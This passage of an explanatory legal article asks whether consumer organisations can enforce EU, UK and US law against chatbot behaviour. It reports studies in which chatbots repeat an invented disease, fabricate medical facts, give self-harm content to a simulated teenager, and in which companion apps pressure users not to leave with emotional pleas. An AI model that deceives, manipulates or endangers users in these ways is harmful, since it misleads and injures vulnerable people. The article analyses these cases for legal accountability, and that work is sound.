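# Can consumer organisations enforce legal obligations on how AI models behave?

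## What does legal standing allow a consumer organisation to do?

Standing is the legal right to bring a particular claim before a court. Usually only people who were harmed themselves have it, such as a customer who lost money to a dishonest trader. Many legal systems make an exception for consumer organisations, which are non-profit bodies set up to protect consumers, such as the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) or Which? in the United Kingdom. Depending on the country, these organisations can go to court over a practice that never harmed them, or require a regulator to respond to them publicly. Lawmakers created most of these powers before AI chatbots existed. Some chatbots now mislead, pressure or endanger their users, and it is unclear how far the powers apply to what a chatbot says.

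### Why courts usually hear only the person harmed

Federal courts in the United States apply a strict version of the rule, derived from the Constitution. In *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), a group of doctors and medical associations challenged the agency's relaxed rules for the abortion drug mifepristone. They lost because the rules did not injure them. The U.S. Supreme Court gave two reasons for requiring a "personal stake". The first is that courts exist to decide people's rights in specific cases, not to answer citizens who "roam the country in search of governmental wrongdoing". The second is that a claimant with something to lose brings concrete facts, which keeps judges from ruling on abstract questions.

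The associations argued that they had standing because they had spent money on petitions and public education. According to the National Law Review's *SCOTUS Update*, the Court replied that an organisation without a concrete injury "cannot spend its way into standing". A consumer group that paid to test a chatbot and disliked the results would face the same objection in federal court.

European courts start from a similar principle. Chambers' *Collective Redress and Class Actions* (2025) explains that German civil procedure traditionally relies on individuals to enforce their own rights, and that a judgment binds only the parties to the case. When Germany widened the right of associations to sue, critics objected that this offended private autonomy, the principle that people decide for themselves whether to pursue a claim, according to Legal 500, a guide to national legal systems. The objection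 has some force when an association seeks compensation, because the money belongs to other people, but much less when it only wants a practice to stop, because such an order takes away nobody's claim.

### Why lawmakers made an exception

Losses in consumer markets are often small and spread over many people. *Explaining qualified entity* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Ursula Pachl of the privacy group noyb as saying it is "not worth it to bring a lawsuit over 200 euros". A trader who wrongly takes 200 euros from each of 100,000 customers gains 20 million euros and may never face a claim.

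The preamble to the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2020/1828* (2020), known as the Representative Actions Directive or RAD, mentions several obstacles to suing besides cost. Consumers may be unsure of their rights or of which procedure to use, and they may be psychologically reluctant to sue. The preamble adds that weak enforcement distorts competition, because traders who break the law gain an advantage over those who obey it.

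Consumers' failure to notice a breach matters even more with AI. A customer can usually see an unexpected charge on a bank statement, but a person who receives a false medical answer may never learn that it was false. The review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* warns that users may accept fluent and credible answers uncritically, particularly when they lack the expertise or time to check them. An organisation that asks a chatbot the same questions many times can notice a pattern of errors that no single user would see.

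A West German reform of 1965 gave consumer organisations the right to take action against unfair traders, according to Facts & Files' *History of German Consumer-Policy*. A European directive of 1998 let approved bodies seek orders to stop unlawful practices, but not recover money. The Representative Actions Directive (RAD), whose rules have applied since June 2023, lets them do both. In 2002, the UK Parliament created a separate right for approved consumer bodies to receive a reasoned reply when they complain to a regulator.

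### Four tools

In the EU, the main legal route is the representative action, a court claim that an organisation brings on behalf of consumers who are not themselves parties. Under the Representative Actions Directive (RAD), only a qualified entity may bring one, meaning an organisation or public body that a member state has designated to bring such actions. It can seek an injunction, redress, or both. The super-complaint is a British procedure, while organisations almost everywhere can file an ordinary complaint with a regulator.

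| Tool | Who decides | Must the organisation show harm? | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injunction | A court, or in some EU countries an administrative authority | No; a breach of the law is enough under the RAD | An order to stop a practice or not to repeat it |
| Redress | A court, or in some EU countries an administrative authority | Usually; national law decides what affected consumers can claim | Compensation, repair, a price reduction or a refund |
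| Super-complaint | A UK regulator, such as the Competition and Markets Authority | Some; a feature of the market must at least appear to harm consumers significantly | A public reply with reasons, which may be that the regulator will do nothing |
| Ordinary complaint | The regulator | Depends on the regulator's rules | Often left to the regulator, which may investigate or take no action |

An injunction requires the least of the claimant. A qualified entity does not have to prove that any consumer suffered a loss or that the trader acted intentionally or negligently, and individual consumers do not have to sign up. In principle, an organisation could therefore act against a dangerous chatbot before anyone is harmed. Redress benefits consumers directly, but someone must identify them and work out what they are legally owed. This is fairly simple when a trader has overcharged people, but much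 harder when a chatbot has given bad advice in a private conversation.

*Enterprise Act 2002, Section 11* (2002) requires the Competition and Markets Authority to publish a response to a super-complaint within 90 days, a duty that does not apply to ordinary complaints. A super-complaint cannot by itself produce an order against a company. According to the official notes to the *Enterprise Act 2002*, the aim is to encourage consumer groups to complain on behalf of consumers collectively.

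### Deceptive, manipulative and unsafe behaviour

A model behaves deceptively when it gives users false or misleading information that they are likely to believe. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team tested for this by inventing a disease called bixonimania. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*, ChatGPT might then have named bixonimania as the cause when a user described sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids. Feltman's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* reports the same of several other popular chatbots.

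In that case, people invented the falsehood and the chatbots repeated it, but chatbots also invent false medical claims on their own. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* cites a 2026 hazard report by the safety organisation ECRI, which found chatbots describing anatomy that does not exist. Such errors can occur without anyone intending them. *Generative AI and health misinformation* traces them to developers optimising language models to produce plausible text, which is not always true.

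Manipulative behaviour exploits a user's emotions or weaknesses to steer what the user does. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user in 1,200 short chats across six companion apps, and recorded how each app replied when the user said goodbye. Five of the apps replied with emotional pressure in 37.4% of cases on average, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. One such reply was, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!"

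The pressure kept people chatting, at least briefly. In an experiment with 1,161 adults, people who received a neutral goodbye sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for about 16 seconds. Those whose chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say sent 3.60 and stayed for about 98 seconds. Curiosity and anger, but not enjoyment, explained the extra engagement. The delay is a small harm, but the participants had met the chatbot only that day, so the experiment cannot show what the same tactic does to someone who has talked to a companion every evening for a year.

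Unsafe behaviour puts the user or someone else in physical or psychological danger, and helping with self-harm is the clearest example. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* describes a test in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm. The chatbot gave harmful content 44% of the time and sometimes wrote out a suicide plan. But in other tests in the review, most chatbots pointed simulated teenagers to crisis services, and newer versions handled explicit statements better than older ones.

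### Why a model's behaviour is hard to treat as a company's conduct

Consumer law regulates what businesses do. The RAD, for instance, defines a practice as "any act or omission by a trader". When a company prints a false claim in a brochure, the act is easy to find because someone wrote and approved the claim. The act behind a chatbot's misleading answer is harder to identify, because no employee wrote the answer and probably none ever saw it. During training, a developer adjusts the model's internal numbers until its text resembles good examples, and the model then generates each reply anew.

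The answers also vary from one run to the next. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five models 30 questions about suicide, repeating each question 100 times by each of the two routes. When asked whether suicide may sometimes be justified, the ChatGPT app answered directly in 34 runs and refused or deflected in the other 66. The Grok app gave a direct answer about the best online help for someone with suicidal thoughts in only 53 of 100 runs. As the Grok question shows, a direct answer is not always harmful. But to describe such a product accurately, a claimant has to state how often it gives a particular kind of answer, whereas a claimant challenging a misleading brochure can submit the brochure itself.

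Cantor and colleagues also warn that chatbot apps "update silently and frequently", so their results from March 2026 may already have been out of date when they published them in October. Courts are even slower. A German case over Snapchat's chatbot has a 2024 file number but only reached its oral hearing in July 2026, and a company can replace a model several times in two years.

The behaviour is still within the company's control, because developers choose the training data, write standing instructions for the model, add filters and decide when to release it. The sixth app in the study of companion farewells, a wellness service called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies in 200 attempts. One app's results cannot prove that its makers' intentions made the difference, but they show that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them. A claimant could therefore define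 the practice as releasing a product with a known tendency, rather than as any single reply. Much depends on whether a court accepts that description.

### Providers and deployers

A chatbot often involves more than one company. The provider develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it in its own service. OpenAI is both provider and deployer when a consumer uses ChatGPT. If a games studio uses OpenAI's model to power a character in a children's game, OpenAI is the provider and the studio is the deployer.

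The difference affects what users experience. A developer's safeguards do not automatically apply when another company uses its model. Cantor and colleagues compared the developers' own apps with the application programming interface (API), which other companies' software uses to reach a model. To the questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous, the models gave direct answers 24.8% of the time through the API and 4.6% of the time in the apps. For the next most dangerous group, the figures were 80.1% and 48.4%. Google's Gemini was an exception, answering directly slightly more often in its app across all the questions. The researchers gave the models no standing instructions through the API, so a careful deployer's product would probably fall somewhere in between.

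The company that deploys a model can also be wholly at fault. De Freitas and colleagues built an experimental companion on OpenAI's GPT-4 and supplied the messages that pressed users to stay when they said goodbye. If it had been a commercial app, a claim over those messages should have been brought against the app's maker rather than OpenAI.

### Four possible targets of a claim

A consumer organisation that objects to an AI product can aim at four different things:

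- Contract terms are the conditions a user accepts on signing up. German associations have long sought injunctions against invalid standard terms, as Legal 500 notes.
- Data use covers what the company does with the information it collects, including what users type into a chat.
- Interface and advertising covers the screens, default settings and marketing around the model.
- Outputs are what the model itself says or does.

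In 2026 vzbv won a case against the Snap Group over Snapchat and its chatbot, My AI. Landgericht Köln's *33 O 120/24* (2026), a ruling of the Cologne regional court, forbids the company to use personal data from My AI chats for advertising without a legal basis. It also forbids two features of the interface, pre-ticked consent boxes and the preselection of alcohol and gambling as advertising topics in minors' accounts. vzbv's notice of the result, *Urteil*, describes the case as a successful claim against Snapchat's AI chatbot, but none of the three prohibitions concerns anything My AI told a user.

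The court defined each forbidden practice by referring to a screenshot that vzbv had annexed to its claim. A contract term or a settings page looks much the same to every user, so one image is enough. A model's outputs differ between users and between runs, and may have changed by the time a judge considers them. Some behaviour is also hard to classify as either output or interface design. An AI companion's plea not to leave is an output, but if the company scripted it to keep people in the app, it also resembles interface design. It is still unclear whether organisations that can win cases over terms, data and screens can also hold a company to its legal obligations for what its model says.

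## Which legal duties cover what a model says or does?

The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States have no general rule that a chatbot must tell the truth. A consumer organisation that objects to a model's answers has to rely on broader duties about how businesses treat customers, how safe products are and how companies build AI systems. Each duty has several conditions, and an answer can be false or dangerous without meeting all of them.

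### What the UCPD forbids

The broadest of these duties comes from the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 (UCPD), which bans misleading and aggressive practices towards consumers. In the memorandum that opens the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the directive, officials call it a "general safety net". It applies before, during and after a sale, and to companies outside the EU that target consumers inside it. A practice can break it in four ways:

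- A misleading action gives consumers false information, or presents true information deceptively, about matters such as a product's price, main characteristics, risks or expected results.
- A misleading omission leaves out material information that consumers need for an informed decision, or hides the commercial intent of a practice.
- An aggressive practice uses harassment, coercion or undue influence to impair a consumer's freedom of choice significantly. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure.
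- Any other practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts consumers' economic behaviour. Professional diligence is the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect from a trader in that field.

A misleading or aggressive practice must also be likely to make consumers take a "transactional decision" that they would not otherwise have taken. This is typically a decision to buy, keep or cancel something, but the EU's Court of Justice reads the term broadly and held in *Trento Sviluppo* (2013) that it includes the decision to enter a shop.

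A single mistake can be a misleading practice, whatever the trader intended. The Court held this in *UPC Magyarország* (2015), where a cable television company had given one customer the wrong end date for a period he had paid for. The ruling helps a claimant whose evidence is a chatbot's occasional false answer, provided that the answer meets the other conditions.

Courts normally judge a practice by its effect on the average consumer, who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. An AI company could argue that such a person would check a medical answer, especially if a line under the chat box warns that the chatbot makes mistakes. The Court of Justice weakened such arguments a little in *Compass Banca* (2024), where it accepted that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions.

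A stricter standard protects vulnerable groups. If a trader could foresee that a practice would distort the behaviour of people who are vulnerable because of their age, credulity, or mental or physical infirmity, the court asks how it affects an average member of that group. Teenagers clearly qualify, but lonely adults, who are likely customers of companion apps, may not, because the directive does not list loneliness.

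The directive also blacklists some practices as unfair in all circumstances, so a claimant need not show any effect on consumers. These include undisclosed paid promotion in editorial content, undisclosed advertisements in search results, and false claims that a product can cure an illness.

### When an answer counts as a commercial practice

All of this applies only to a "commercial practice", which is anything a trader does or communicates that is directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. Whether a chatbot's answer qualifies depends largely on how closely it relates to the company's own business.

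The clearest case is a shop's chatbot that gives a customer the wrong price or refund period. The law firm Covington & Burling advises companies on its blog, Inside Privacy, that they remain fully responsible for what their chatbots tell consumers. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about a discount for bereaved travellers, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024.

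A companion app that pleads with a user not to leave also fits the UCPD fairly well. The message keeps a customer using the service, much as a telephone company's staff do when they try to talk someone out of cancelling. It is harder to show that the message affects a transactional decision, since the user may neither pay nor cancel. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive treats the decision to continue using a service as transactional, but it does not bind courts.

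The directive is much harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot that gives a false answer about an eye disease, because the answer is the service itself rather than a description of it. Similarly, if a language teacher explains a verb wrongly, the pupil may have a complaint under the contract, but the school has not misled anyone about what it sells. A claimant could reply that the definition covers supply as well as promotion, and that the company supplies answers. Even if a court agreed, the ban on misleading actions requires the false information to concern a product and influence a transactional decision, and a user who believes a false diagnosis has not necessarily decided anything about the chatbot.

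Some outputs avoid this problem because they are about the product. A chatbot that claims to be a licensed therapist gives the user false information about the service's characteristics, and the user may well keep using or paying for the service as a result. A consumer organisation that wants to test how the UCPD applies to outputs would do better to start with such claims than with medical errors.

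The Court of Justice has not settled these questions. According to Pliauškaitė in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, the first generative AI case to reach the court concerns press publishers' rights, and as of November 2026 it had produced only an adviser's non-binding opinion.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, regulates AI systems directly, so a claimant does not need to show that there was a commercial practice. Article 110 allows the Act to be enforced through representative actions. But few of the Act's duties concern what a chatbot tells an individual user.

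Article 5 comes closest. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and has applied since 2 February 2025. A claimant has to establish a chain of facts:

1. The system uses such a technique.
2. The technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
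4. The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It requires significant harm but not a manipulative technique.

That last condition would defeat many claims. The manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues tested delayed people only briefly, which is not a significant harm. The Act's preamble helps claimants somewhat because it includes harm that accumulates over time and does not require the company to have intended the harm. A claimant could therefore argue that the same tactic gradually damages a dependent user's health, but would need a study of long-term users to support this.

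The word "purposefully" causes a different difficulty. A scripted plea for the user to stay is clearly purposeful, but a model that learned to flatter because users rated flattering answers highly may have the same effect although nobody chose the technique. An ordinary factual error is even less likely to fall under the ban. Roeingh (2026) observes in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that Article 5 "was not designed with people forming relationships with conversational AI in mind".

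Article 50 is easier to apply but requires much less. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. In 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would delay the Act's high-risk rules and the requirement for machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, but not this duty. A claimant would have a strong case if a chatbot claimed to be human, but a chatbot that says it is an AI complies with Article 50 even if it then gives dangerous advice.

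Articles 53 and 55 apply to providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Under Article 53, a provider must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds duties for the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

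These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission, which supervises these providers, has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026.

Article 55 covers a model that helps users harm themselves only if the risk is systemic. Risks to public health can be systemic, but they have to come from the model's advanced capabilities and affect the EU market as a whole. The code of practice that many developers follow lists "harmful manipulation" as a systemic risk, but describes it as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. One teenager's conversation with a model falls well short of that. An organisation would do better to argue that the provider failed to test for a danger affecting millions of users, which is a claim about the company's procedures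 rather than any particular answer.

### Product safety and product liability

Product safety law is concerned with danger, so it suits the most serious behaviour better than the UCPD does. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since 13 December 2024, requires companies to sell only safe products. A safe product presents no risk, or only a minimal and acceptable one, in normal or reasonably foreseeable use. The safety assessment must consider vulnerable users such as children and, where relevant, the product's ability to learn and change.

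A talking toy with a chatbot inside is clearly a product, but it is less certain that a chatbot on a website is one, because the regulation defines a product as an "item" without mentioning software. The AI Act's preamble describes the regulation as a safety net for AI systems "related to products" that the high-risk rules don't cover, but a company could argue that this phrase means only AI inside physical goods.

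For compensation claims, the new Product Liability Directive expressly counts software as a product, and its preamble treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 directive. A company that supplies a model for someone else's app can be liable as the maker of a defective component. Free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt.

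A product is defective if it does not provide the safety a person is entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts must consider how the company presented the product, how people would foreseeably use it, its users' particular needs, and whether it can keep learning after release. The claimant need not prove negligence but must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. New rules on disclosure and presumptions make this somewhat easier. Damage includes death, physical injury, medically recognised harm to psychological health, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not include purely financial loss, so a user who bought a useless remedy on a chatbot's advice could not recover the price this way.

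The hardest question is whether a bad answer makes the software defective. The directive's preamble states that information is not a product, and gives the content of media files and e-books as examples. The Court of Justice had already made a similar distinction in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had mistakenly advised readers with rheumatic pain to apply grated horseradish for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service unrelated to the physical paper.

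A chatbot's software generates its answers, and a flaw in that software can produce the same dangerous answer for thousands of people, which supports holding the company liable. An AI company could respond that its chatbot is a kind of newspaper that supplies information of varying quality, but a newspaper's paper and ink do not produce its advice. The argument for liability is even stronger when the complaint concerns a missing safeguard, such as a failure to detect that a user is suicidal, because a safeguard is a function of the software rather than information. No court has yet had to choose between these arguments under the new directive.

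### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the UCPD with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to agree on it. Companies would then have 12 months to prepare. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes this as short for a law that would require so many interface changes.

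Several changes would help with claims about emotional pressure. The legal scholars Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that continuing to use a service would expressly count as a transactional decision. A claimant could then rely on the companion app's farewell without needing non-binding guidance. Article 10 would forbid any trader to design or operate an online interface in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, whereas a similar ban in the Digital Services Act covers only online platforms. It is unclear whether a chatbot's words are part of its "interface", but some companion apps offer no interface except conversation.

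Article 17 would deal with addictive features. These include AI systems that simulate personal relationships to prolong interaction, according to Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on a leaked draft. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the proposal and a separate bill on children's safety are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

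However, the main duty under Article 17 is modest. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, explains in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that companies would largely have to provide an off switch for addictive features. The Commission considered having these features off by default but decided against it, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Yet in its consultation, 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. Domínguez de Olazábal fears that a company could defend manipulation by arguing that users can switch it off, and wants lawmakers to clarify that some addictive features may be unlawful even when users have that option.

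The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, objects to the whole category. Its head of European technology policy, Patrick Grady, argues in a statement (ITIF, 2026) that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that a test of "compulsive" or "excessive" use could apply equally to books and television. The second criticism matters more in court, because a judge can find that a company put unfair pressure on customers without a medical diagnosis, but needs some way to tell excessive use from enthusiastic use.

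The proposal would also change who counts as vulnerable. Under Article 5(3), a person could be vulnerable because of a "specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair their judgement. Sibony and colleagues welcome the move away from fixed categories of people. A recently bereaved user would probably qualify. The loneliness and exhaustion that Domínguez de Olazábal mentions might not be grave enough, although a companion app may well be able to detect both from what users tell it.

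Other provisions deal with AI agents that buy things. According to Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, Articles 26 and 27 would require consumers to choose whether an agent needs approval for every contract, some or none. Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) adds that consumers would gain access to human customer service and that the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

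False medical answers would remain as difficult to challenge as before. The Commission writes that the new rules apply only to commercial practices between businesses and consumers, so a claimant would still have to show that giving the answer was such a practice.

A separate bill, the EU KIDS Act, would go further for children. The Commission proposed it on 17 September 2026. Article 14 would require providers of AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use to avoid features and behaviours "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, these systems could not reuse what a minor had told them in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Roeingh gives the example of a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, claims to have missed the child and promises always to be there. Months of such messages might be harmful even if no single message looks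 harmful. Unlike Article 5 of the AI Act, this duty would not require significant harm, but a claimant would still need a way to distinguish dependency from ordinary attachment.

### The United Kingdom and the United States

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has rules similar to those of the UCPD. Under *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, published by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in March 2026, a business is responsible for what its AI agent does just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company designed or provides the agent. The law firm HSF Kramer likewise concludes that the rules apply to AI agents' conduct as they do to human conduct. Fines for breaking them can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

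The guidance largely answers the objection that nobody at the company wrote the words. It also helps define professional diligence, since the CMA expects businesses to test an agent before release, have a person check its answers regularly and correct problems quickly. A company that never checked its chatbot's answers would struggle to show it had taken reasonable care.

Most of the CMA's examples involve a company's dealings with its own customers, such as refunds and marketing. In one example, however, the agent's output is the service itself. If a service uses an agent to find the cheapest deals, the CMA expects the results to be accurate. A claimant could cite this against the argument that consumer law covers only statements about the product. But the example still concerns a purchase, and a regulator's guidance does not bind a court. Under the guidance, responsibility also falls on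 the business that uses the agent, which may not be the developer of the model.

Every US state and the District of Columbia has a law against unfair or deceptive business practices. A claimant alleging deception usually has to show a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material, meaning likely to affect their choices. Many states follow the federal test, under which a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The District's Consumer Protection Procedures Act (CPPA) is particularly broad because a practice can violate it even if no one was misled or harmed.

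The unfairness test suits dangerous outputs better than the deception test because it does not depend on a false statement. Help with self-harm can cause substantial injury, and a 13-year-old in distress cannot reasonably be expected to avoid that injury. The company may respond that the Constitution protects a chatbot's answers as speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case over a teenager's suicide, a federal court in Florida was not prepared to accept that argument at an early stage. It let product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions within it. European law draws a similar distinction between software and information.

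Some states have also begun to regulate companion chatbots directly. California's law, SB 243, requires operators to maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm from reaching users. People can sue under it without waiting for a regulator (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*). However, the claimant must have suffered an injury, which makes it difficult for an organisation to sue on its own behalf.

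### How four behaviours fare under these duties

The table shows how duties in force, or about to take effect, apply to four kinds of behaviour, assuming that the Product Liability Directive applies. Results under UK law would be largely the same as those under the UCPD. "Easy" and "hard" refer only to the legal conditions. These ratings are a judgement, since courts have decided very few of these points.

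| Behaviour | UCPD | AI Act | Product safety and liability | US state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False health advice | Easy: showing that the answer is false. Hard: linking it to a product and a transactional decision | Hard: an error is not a purposeful technique | Easy: injury counts as damage. Hard: the answer may be mere information | Easy: showing that the answer is false. Hard: showing that it is material to a consumer's choice |
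| Emotional pressure to stay | Easy: identifying the pressure. Hard: showing a position of power and a significant loss of free choice | Easy: identifying the technique, if scripted. Hard: significant harm | Hard: needs a recognised psychological injury | Hard: substantial injury that users could not avoid by closing the app |
| Hidden advertising in an answer | Easy: the blacklist requires no proof of effect. Hard: showing that someone paid | Hard: significant harm | Hard: financial loss does not count | Easy: payment is material. Hard: showing that someone paid |
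| Help with self-harm | Easy: foreseeing that some users are vulnerable. Hard: there may be no transactional decision | Easy: significant harm. Hard: a manipulative technique or an exploited vulnerability | Easy: serious damage and a foreseeable danger. Hard: cause, and the information argument | Easy: substantial injury. Hard: the free-speech defence |

Of the four, hidden advertising is the best case for consumer law, although it is the least dangerous. A claimant may need to prove little more than payment. An AI company might rely on *RLvS* (2013), in which the Court of Justice held that the UCPD did not apply to a free newspaper that had published sponsored articles without proper labels, because the articles promoted other companies' products and not the newspaper. But lawmakers have since added undisclosed advertisements in search results to the blacklist, and a chatbot that recommends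 hotels in reply to a question looks more like a search engine than a newspaper.

Help with self-harm is the most serious behaviour in the table, but the UCPD deals with consumers' economic decisions and leaves health and safety rules to other laws. Product liability law fits better, but it is meant to compensate people after an injury. An organisation that wants to act beforehand has to rely on the General Product Safety Regulation, whose definition of a product is uncertain, or on Article 5's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities.

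### Why advertising about safety is easier to attack

Suppose a company advertises a companion app with the promise that it "always directs users in crisis to professional help". A consumer organisation asks the app for help in a crisis 100 times, and three of the replies don't mention professional help. To challenge the replies themselves, the organisation has to find a legal duty that covers them, and the company can answer that 97% is a good result. The organisation can more easily challenge the advertisement, because three failures are enough to show that "always" is false.

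The other conditions are also easier to meet. An advertisement is a commercial practice by definition, and this one describes a main characteristic of the product. A parent might choose the app because of it, which is a transactional decision. The claimant can submit the advertisement itself, even after the company has changed the model. Under the UCPD, a court can also require a trader to produce evidence that its factual claims are accurate, so the company may have to reveal its test results or lose the case. The CMA applies the same principle to AI when it warns businesses not to overstate what an agent "can or cannot do".

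Companies can reduce the risk by choosing their words carefully. A statement such as "we take safety seriously" is too vague to disprove, and an honest figure for how often a safeguard fails would be hard to challenge. A company that loses in court can also delete the statement and leave the model unchanged.

The organisation could also argue that the company misleads parents by staying silent. If the company knows that its safeguards often fail in long conversations, that is arguably material information that parents need before choosing the app. This claim relates more directly to the model's behaviour, because the company must either disclose the weakness or fix it, but the organisation has to prove how often the safeguards fail. Past advertising may also count against the company in a product liability case, because the level of safety users were entitled to expect depends partly on how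 the company presented the app.

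## How does a representative action against an AI developer work in the European Union?

To sue over a model's behaviour, a consumer organisation needs both a legal duty that covers the behaviour and the right to bring the claim. In the EU, that right depends on the Representative Actions Directive (RAD) and the national laws that implement it. Every member state must offer at least one procedure that meets the directive's minimum standards, but national law decides matters such as admissibility, evidence and appeals. The same claim about a chatbot may therefore succeed in one country and fail in another.

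### Who may sue, and under which laws

The organisation first asks a member state to designate it as a qualified entity. Article 4 sets common criteria for organisations that want to sue in other member states as well:

- It is a non-profit legal person and is not insolvent.
- It has publicly worked to protect consumers for at least 12 months.
- Its statutes show a legitimate interest in protecting consumers.
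- No business with an economic interest in the case influences it, including through funding.
- It publishes information about its funding, management and activities.

Member states may set other criteria for actions in their own courts, and may designate an organisation for a single case. These rules favour established consumer groups. A charity founded to reduce catastrophic risks from AI may be better at testing models, but it could fail the requirement about its statutes. It could still run the tests for a qualified entity's case.

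The claim must also concern a law listed in the directive's Annex I. The December 2024 version of the list (European Union, 2024) has 68 entries, including the UCPD, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the directive on contracts for digital content and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms. The list also covers product safety and product liability. A claim based only on a country's general negligence law falls outside the directive, although member states may open their procedures to such claims.

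### Stopping a practice

An injunction under Article 8 requires no proof of loss or fault, so a developer cannot avoid one by showing that it did not expect a harmful answer or cannot explain it. Some countries require the organisation to consult the company first. If the practice continues two weeks after the request for consultation, the organisation can sue.

Courts can also issue provisional orders. The directive's preamble, as adopted, envisages banning a practice before it begins if it might cause serious or irreversible harm. In theory, an organisation could seek such a ban on an AI companion for children that a company has announced but not released, but it would struggle to show how the product behaves, because nobody outside the company can use it.

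The directive also covers practices that have already stopped, which matters because AI companies often update their models. In *Meldebutton „Problem mit einem Produkt“ verstößt gegen DSA* (2026), a large online marketplace argued before OLG Bamberg, a German higher regional court, that the organisation suing it was relying on an outdated help page and that a court could not prohibit conduct that had ended. The court still prohibited the marketplace from explaining its recommendation system so poorly. The same objection may fail for an AI company that replaces a model during a case.

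An injunction case can help consumers get compensation later. While the case is pending, the time limits for consumers' own claims stop running. Once the ruling is final, consumers and organisations can use it as evidence in claims for redress over the same practice.

### Getting money back

Redress under Article 9 can include compensation, repairs, replacements, refunds or ending the contract, but not punitive damages. The directive only provides a procedure, so consumers must already have a right to the remedy under EU or national law.

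The organisation does not have to name every consumer when it sues, but it must describe the group. The court checks early whether the claims suit a joint action. Billing records can show who paid for a feature that never worked, but a court might have to read each person's conversations to compensate users for dangerous advice.

Each member state decides whether consumers must sign up to benefit from an action (opt-in) or are included unless they object (opt-out). People who live in another country always have to opt in. The choice matters most when losses are small, because few people will fill in a form to recover them.

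The parties can also settle, and the court may invite them to do so. The court must check whether the settlement breaks mandatory law or contains unenforceable terms, and some countries also let it reject an unfair settlement. An approved settlement binds the consumers concerned unless national law lets them decline it. In a case about an AI product, the parties might agree on regular outside testing, which a judge could be reluctant to impose.

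### Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland

| | Germany | Netherlands | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main laws | Injunctions Act (UKlaG); a separate act for redress (VDuG) since October 2023 | Collective action law (WAMCA) since 2020, adapted to the RAD in 2023 | Representative actions act of 2023, in force since April 2024 |
| Who may sue | Associations on an official list; qualified entities from other member states | Non-profit foundations and associations that meet tests of governance and representativeness; foreign qualified entities | Bodies that the responsible minister has designated; foreign qualified entities |
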